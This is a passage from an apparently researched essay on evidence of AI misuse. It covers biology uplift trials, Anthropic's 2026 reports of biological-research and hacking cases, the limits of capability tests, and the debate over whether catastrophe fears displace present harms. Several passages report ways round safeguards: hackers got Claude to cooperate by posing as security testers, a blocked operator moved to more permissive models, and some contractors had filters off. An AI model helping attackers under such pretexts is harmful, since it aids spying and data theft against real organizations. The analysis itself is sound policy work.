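| GPT-4, January 2024 | Biologists and students | Internet only | Slightly better answers, not statistically significant |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 12 biologists | Internet only, or an older Claude model | Better plans, none complete |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Five teams, each with a biologist, an operations specialist and a skilled AI user | None reported | Critical gaps in every plan |
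| Beam, November 2026 | A small group of novices | Kimi K3 | No statistically significant difference |

The strongest sign of uplift in Anthropic's June tests came from a harmless exercise in which Anthropic paired six biologists with AI experts and asked them to protect a crop from an imaginary pathogen. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist beat all three teams with a specialist. The teams took 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

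Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with five biologists and a newer model, Mythos 5.1. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, though graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. With only five or six teams, the rankings mean little, but both exercises suggest that AI removed much of the specialists' advantage on paper.

### Novices in a laboratory

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a good plan is of little use to someone who can't carry it out, and it was unclear whether such a model would let a beginner do laboratory work they couldn't do without it.

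*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble producing a virus, using a harmless one. A random half had only the internet, while the others also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

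Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. Its members also tended to get further before failing. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group had succeeded.

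The models often gave wrong answers on one of the tasks, and novices may not have known enough to notice. People who used AI more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to think it less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

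In a companion study, subject experts and forecasters with good track records predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would finish. They overestimated both how easy the tasks were and how much AI would help.

### What the laboratory trial leaves open

Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of finishing. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. This range makes a very large effect unlikely for these novices and these models.

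The result is much weaker evidence about people with training. Suppose that a task requires both knowledge and manual skill, and that AI raises the chance of getting the knowledge right from 30% to 90%. If a novice can do the manual work only 5% of the time, their chance of success rises from 1.5% to 4.5%, a difference that a trial of this size would probably miss. If a biologist from a neighboring field can do it 80% of the time, their chance rises from 24% to 72%. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI may help such people bridge gaps between fields, while specialists in the relevant field mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

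The models have also changed since the trial, in which participants mainly used systems such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks of the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. In other ways, the trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and worked on separate, partly simplified tasks.

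AI gives novices far more help with work on a computer. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology questions and design tasks as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with an expert comparison, although the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, found that every AI agent they tested outperformed the median expert on three computer-based tasks.

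In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, meaning the practical skill that people supposedly can't learn from instructions. They point to a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. His success doesn't show how many others would fail, and it involved a bomb rather than a pathogen. But the laboratory trial gives their argument some support. More than half of the novices without AI managed to grow human cells, a task the trial's researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor.

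### Five biological cases

Until recently, evidence of biological misuse came mostly from research settings, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report described five cases from its own service in which people used Claude for research that could support weapons development.

The people involved were working scientists, some in state-supported programs, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm. They used Claude from places where the company doesn't offer it, so the cases count as misuse even if all the research was meant to produce medicines.

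In the first case, a safety filter blocked requests for help with a grant application for work at a military research institute that would make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform the researchers were using, but its operator was back within days and began using more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. The research continued despite the block, and Claude later helped edit some of its written results.

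In the second case, a researcher studying bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Filters on the stronger models confined the researcher to weaker ones, and Anthropic judged that the weaker models gave limited, mostly clerical help. In the third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for virus research in about an hour. The filter allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

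The last two cases involved toxins that could be used to develop painkillers or weapons. Anthropic designed its filter to keep novices away from known catastrophic weapons, so the filter let most of this work through. A stricter filter would also have blocked many researchers looking for new drugs.

Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, called the cases "chilling." Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, was more guarded. He said the company didn't know whether the research planned for the military institute was meant for weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

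These cases are poor evidence that an attack is near, and Anthropic doesn't present them that way. But they suggest that trials with novices leave out an important group. All five cases involved people who already had scientific training, and in several cases they apparently had access to a laboratory.

Even when a company ranks a threat first, protection against it also isn't guaranteed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for some contractors for eleven months. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report.

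### From limited help to hacking campaigns

OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, already tracked cyberattacks, though there was little known misuse at the time. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft reported that hackers linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used AI models for tasks such as translation, research and fixing code. OpenAI said GPT-4 offered only limited help with attacks beyond what other tools could already provide.

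Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a later and much more serious case, in which a group used Claude in a spying operation. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025, according to AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025). SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that AI did 80–90% of the work against about 30 organizations, and that Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence." Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) reports that the hackers broke into only a small number of their targets.

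Some security researchers were unconvinced. Kevin Beaumont, a British specialist, objected that the hackers had used familiar techniques and that Anthropic had published no technical traces that defenders could check. Anthropic said that Claude had sometimes exaggerated or made up results, so the hackers had to verify them. The 80–90% figure measures the amount of work, and the hackers still chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

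Anthropic's September 2026 report added several cases, including the four in the table.

| Who | Targets | What they obtained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts, among much else |
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Companies, including software suppliers | Data on about 200 customers of one supplier, among much else |
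| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organizations | Student data from an education company and citizen records from a government agency |
| One French-speaking activist | Political parties, media and think tanks in Europe | About 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions |

These cases are easier to check than the one from 2025. Anthropic published technical traces for several of its 2026 cases, and Microsoft had separately described one of the Russian group's methods in July. Outsiders still can't verify how much of the work Claude did, because only Anthropic has the conversations.

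In 2023, anyone who ranked AI misuses by recorded cases would have put AI-run hacking at or near the bottom. By the rule of three, the record was too short to rule out frequent attacks. Within three years there were several serious cases, in addition to the 832 banned accounts described earlier.

Early attention to cyber misuse did not prevent the 2025 campaign. The hackers got Claude to cooperate by pretending to be security testers. But Anthropic already had a team looking for such abuse, which is how it found the campaign and closed the accounts.

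### Lone hackers and states

Anthropic concluded from its 2026 cases that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. It said that campaigns like those of the activist and the criminals would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

The activist's case fits this best, since one person apparently did the work of a team. But Anthropic chose its most notable cases and had no comparison group, so the claim about what such people could have done without AI is a judgment. Small groups also did great damage before chatbots were common. Lapsus$, a loose group that included British teenagers, broke into Nvidia and Uber in 2022. ShinyHunters was well known for large thefts before these cases.

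Anthropic's claim is narrower than it may sound. The Next Web summarized the cases as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones." AI may have reduced the advantage of having many programmers, but a state can still protect its hackers from arrest, combine stolen data with other intelligence and keep up an operation for years.

AI can still do much more harm by making attacks cheaper. If it halves the cost of an attempt and criminals therefore make twice as many, expected losses double even if each attempt works no better than before. The police reports and insurance claims mentioned earlier could show whether this is happening, and police could also track how many people took part in the attacks they solve.

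### What capability tests can predict

In biology, models that outscored most experts on written questions gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory. Some cyber tests, by contrast, may have understated the threat. In ten attempts without human help, Claude Opus 4.6 never completed a simulated attack on a company network. Yet criminals using Claude models no stronger than the Opus series stole data from real companies in 2026. Real attackers can look for a weakly defended target and step in when the model gets stuck, neither of which was possible in the simulation.

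A test is therefore more informative when it includes the skills and resources an attacker would have. These may be stolen passwords and some experience for hacking, or a doctorate and access to a laboratory for biology, as in Anthropic's five cases. No one appears to have published a laboratory trial with trained biologists.

Fears about hacking came true, but that is only weak evidence for the fears about biology. Many people were already hacking for money, they can try again within minutes of failing, and all the work happens on computers, where AI is most useful. Few people want to make a pathogen, and anyone who tries needs materials, works slowly and may infect themselves. However, companies can learn from many small hacking cases before a very large one, and they may get no such warning in biology.

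Companies therefore justify their biological safeguards by what a model can do and how bad an attack would be, and they adopt them while the tests are still inconclusive. Anthropic said in April that it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic training make a known weapon, and applied strong filters anyway. In June, it rated the catastrophic risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "low, but higher than for any previous model." If a filter barely hinders honest researchers, weak evidence may be enough to justify it. Blocking a large share of biology questions would require better evidence, because it would harm patients as well as researchers.

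Sceptics have good reason to question how companies reach such ratings. Anthropic chose most of the tests, set the levels that count as worrying and published the results itself. As models pass more of the automated tests, the ratings depend more on small panels. In September, three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1. Two judged its help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero.

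Companies can also change their warning levels, so they shouldn't be the only ones to decide whether their models have reached them. In June, Anthropic's "high concern" level for one automated test required a model to get past every check for at least one of ten pathogens. In September, it required a model to do so for all ten. Neither model reached even the lower level of concern, and Anthropic planned to drop the test because it doubted that the results meant much.

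Commercial interests could push a company to overstate or understate a threat, since frightening warnings can be good advertising and a rating of "low" allows the company to release its next model. Anthropic published its September threat report while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story. In the same story, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, objected that companies were making value judgments for society "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight."

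Hong and colleagues' trial avoids some of these problems. They registered their main measure in advance and published a result that disappointed people on both sides. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry group, paid for part of the trial, but Hong and colleagues say funders had no authority over the design.

Even a perfect trial would measure only how much AI helps with laboratory work. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would expect human-caused outbreaks to be about twice as likely if a future trial found a much larger effect, with AI making novices five times as successful. This is an opinion, and the forecasters had overestimated the first trial's success rates, but they were right to treat novices' success in the lab and the likelihood of an outbreak as different quantities.

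## Whether concern about catastrophe displaces concern about present harm

Some critics believe that talk of future catastrophe causes displacement on a large scale, meaning that people whom AI is already hurting get less attention than they otherwise would. For example, the biologists and engineers who test models for dangerous abilities could have worked on fraud or sexual deepfakes instead.

The dispute became prominent in 2023, when it was mostly about AI systems escaping human control and causing extinction, not misuse. In March, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful systems and cited a paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four replied that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the letter's good recommendations and steered discussion toward imagined "powerful digital minds," according to Fox Business' *Tech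 experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they blamed present harms on the people and companies that deploy automated systems. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

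That June, Nature published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." *Big bang, low bar*, a reply, quotes the editorial's conclusion that frightening stories about extinction are not constructive, while serious discussion of actual risks is. In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender listed deepfake pornography among the existing dangers.

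Britain's House of Lords warned policymakers not to let exaggerated fears for human existence distract them, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The near-term security risks the Lords named were all misuses: cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation.

The "distraction argument," as Roytburg and Miller (2025) call it in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, is that talent, money and attention are finite, so a focus on unlikely catastrophes postpones justice for people suffering now. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* applies the same reasoning to policy, recommending that officials and researchers with limited resources spend most of their time on more urgent risks.

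Others reply that concern about one danger from AI need not reduce concern about another. Someone frightened by one may start to notice others, and may spend less time on unrelated subjects instead of on other AI risks. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that people can take extinction seriously and still talk about present harms, and that fixing present problems could help prevent later ones. A working group at the Institute for Advanced Study agreed that both kinds of risk "warrant urgent attention," according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*.

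The two groups also support some of the same remedies. Gebru and her coauthors backed the letter's proposal for watermarks and other ways of tracing synthetic media, which they had themselves recommended. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* found that papers on AI safety and AI ethics shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. But 95.4% of the 3,555 papers did not engage with the other field, and only 59 tried to bring the two together.

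### Where attention is limited

Concern about catastrophe could displace concern about present harm in public opinion, press coverage, legislation, funding or companies' use of staff, and the effect may differ among them. A person can become more worried about everything at once, but a newspaper's front page, a committee's calendar and a foundation's yearly budget have less room to grow, so displacement is more plausible there.

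Displacement is most plausible inside a company that is about to release a model. Suppose that 20 testers work on common misuses and 10 on biological weapons. If the company moves five testers from the first group to the second, common misuses lose a quarter of their testers. If it hires five more biologists instead, the first group stays the same size, but the company might otherwise have hired five fraud specialists. It might also have hired no one, if only the fear of a biological attack persuaded its managers to enlarge the team. Staff records would show the transfer, but not whom the company would have hired without that fear.

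### Experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public in three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate risks, or its benefits. A fourth group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of The New York Times to keep the style consistent. In the first study, participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes. Because that question conflated how likely an outcome was with how serious it would be, participants in the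 second study rated these separately, and those in the third answered all three questions.

The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. The last column gives the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

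| What participants rated | Study and scale | Change in points | Adjusted probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
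| Likelihood of immediate harm within ten years | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it occurred | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk without consistently making them less worried about immediate harm. In the first study, concern about both rose. The best evidence for displacement comes from the second study, where concern about immediate harm fell by 0.42 points, a drop that only just missed statistical significance. The larger third study did not reproduce this drop. Its figures imply a plausible range of about −0.2 to +0.4 points for the change in concern, so a drop of 0.42 is unlikely. Participants in the third study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

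These experiments are good evidence against the idea that a few alarming stories make people forget present problems. They are weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, because participants read five headlines once. Newspapers may also run a story about extinction in place of one about fraud, so it matters how reading about extinction compares with reading about fraud, as well as with reading nothing. The immediate harms were mostly problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses, so the experiments didn't test whether fear of biological weapons reduces concern about scams.

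The results also don't apply directly to legislators, funders or companies. Participants could give every danger a high rating, but a foundation has to divide its budget among applicants. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far when it cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true." Hoes herself said only, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of attention to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, still calls the question contested and says that the experiments don't settle it for funding, expertise or regulatory attention.

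No independent team appears to have repeated the experiments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard, whose median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. The reported changes all concern existential risk, so they can't show whether other worries shrank. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages and argued that nearby harms, such as losing a job, raise public concern, while extinction has failed to mobilize people. If they are right, advocates for more attention to common harms may have less reason to worry about talk of extinction than they think.

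A better experiment would ask participants, after reading the headlines, to divide $100 million among work on scams, sexual deepfakes and biological weapons. Researchers could give the same task to legislators' staff and grant officers, telling one group that the total was fixed and allowing another to ask for more.

### News and legislation

There is little evidence about press coverage. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose after the wave of extinction warnings in spring 2023, but general curiosity about AI following ChatGPT's release may explain the rise. Researchers could count articles about AI-enabled fraud in the weeks before and after a major warning of catastrophe, and compare them with coverage of other fraud to account for ordinary changes in the news.

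The British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 is the clearest example of limited space on a political agenda. Three of its four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness together. The organizers said that existing international bodies were better placed to handle present harms. Whether the summit's focus displaced attention to those harms depends on whether those bodies addressed them.

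Laws and government policies show little sign that concern about catastrophe displaces concern about present harm. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days before the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, covered fraud, bias, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. In 2025, Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which addresses sexual deepfakes, and California passed SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risks. The UK AI Security Institute's new remit, also from 2025, included fraud and child sexual abuse alongside weapons.

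But counting laws is a crude test, because a short law on an easy subject counts as much as one that took years of work. Nobody seems to have measured how many hours legislators and their staff spend on each AI misuse, or whether a hearing on biological weapons delays one on scams. The laws show that governments can act on both kinds of harm, but not whether concern about catastrophe reduced what they did about common harms.

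### Papers and grants

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Between 2020 and 2025, safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282 (0.5% to 6.4% of all papers), and ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 (4.6% to 6.0%). Safety overtook ethics, but the number of ethics papers also grew. Both could grow because the conferences accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020.

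At the general conferences on machine learning and language, by contrast, ethics fell to 4.2% of papers in 2025 while safety reached 6.4%. Displacement could be part of the reason. But only one of the 2,182 safety papers was mainly about biological risk, and 11 were about testing for dangerous capabilities. Most were about understanding models' inner workings, attacking models to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended.

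Silva mainly objects that growing interest in safety did little for people whom AI already harms. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, and none named Black communities. The study's definitions classified most work on social bias as ethics, but Silva also checked the papers' wording separately from these labels. The finding matters even if no ethics researcher lost a grant, because a fast-growing field could have done more work on these harms.

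The field of AI safety probably did not grow mainly by recruiting from AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. The fields still overlap, since about half of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both. Safety and ethics may also compete for new students, which a study of existing authors would not detect.

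Grants also show no sign of displacement in the first months after the 2023 warnings. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant was $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount roughly quadrupled. In November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work that centered on present harms. However, these funders already cared about such harms, and grants can take months to arrange. A stronger test would be to follow donors who support both kinds of work and check what they cut when they spend more on catastrophic risks.

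### Staff time inside a company

The claim has the least evidence on the point that matters most for misuse, which is how AI companies divide their staff's time. Companies don't publish how many hours staff spend on each misuse, and outsiders disagree about whether OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team. Published research is a poor substitute for this information. Strauss and colleagues found that safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities', while work on ethics and bias had far more influence in academic research than in corporate research. Concern about catastrophe may have displaced corporate work on ethics and bias, or companies may have hired people with different interests from the start.

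Companies could settle much of this question by giving an independent auditor their staffing records. The auditor would compare hours spent on fraud, sexual images and weapons before and after each company adopted a safety framework. Because companies adopted frameworks at different times, the auditor could also check whether work on fraud slowed at those that had just adopted one but not at the others. Even then, a scandal or a new law in the same month could distort the comparison.

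### Safeguards that serve both

Displacement matters less when one safeguard, such as identity checks on accounts, works against both common and catastrophic misuse. If a company verifies who its customers are, a banned scammer can't return simply by using a new email address, and neither can someone banned for asking how to make a pathogen more dangerous. But the checks also reduce every customer's privacy, shut out people without documents, and can fail against an offender with a stolen identity.

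The same monitoring software can link accounts whether their owners run a spam network or break into companies, but each kind of misuse still needs its own classifier and specialists.

Incident reporting can also help address both catastrophic risks and present harms if companies use one system with clearly defined categories. Investigators could then notice that a person banned for scams on one service was attempting cyberattacks on another. A vague reporting form would cause the same kind of confusion that arose over Amazon's child-abuse reports. Frontier Model Forum members could also extend their information-sharing agreement to organized fraud.

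Many other safeguards help with only one kind of harm. Removing dangerous biology from a model's training data does nothing to prevent voice cloning. The Take It Down Act's removal rule covers intimate images posted without consent, and a bank's delay on large transfers helps only against fraud. An organization with a fixed budget has to choose among such safeguards.

### Preparing society instead of the model

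Account checks and filters also fail when people download a model and run it themselves. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) observes that much work on AI risk focuses on finding dangerous abilities and limiting access to them. It proposes also increasing society's ability to adapt. This makes society harder to harm and quicker to recover, which is often called resilience.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defense and say it must become central. In November they announced a research organization to study how institutions can cope with advanced AI. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protection that doesn't depend on making every model safe or keeping dangerous ones out of people's hands. Alignment, which means making models behave as their designers intend,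 would be only one defense among many.

Their argument avoids part of the displacement dispute, because some protective measures are useful whichever danger turns out to be worse. A hospital that can restore its records from a backup is better protected against both ordinary criminals and a state's hackers. Better disease surveillance would help with natural outbreaks even if nobody ever used AI to cause an outbreak.

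But a budget for resilience also has to be divided. Backups don't recover a pensioner's stolen savings, and disease surveillance can detect an epidemic only after it has begun. If a pathogen spreads faster than hospitals and vaccine makers can respond, keeping the attacker from getting help may save more lives. Kapoor and his coauthors favor a broad set of defenses, which allows for such cases but does not by itself determine how much to spend on each defense.

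Funders may be committing money to AI resilience before experts agree on what it means. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI." The more than 50 experts who gave Woollaston their views did not entirely agree on what resilience means. To some it meant restoring a system after an AI agent had deleted something, and to others it meant giving regulators proof of good governance. If the foundation published the harm each grant was meant to reduce, researchers could see how it divides its money between common and catastrophic misuse.
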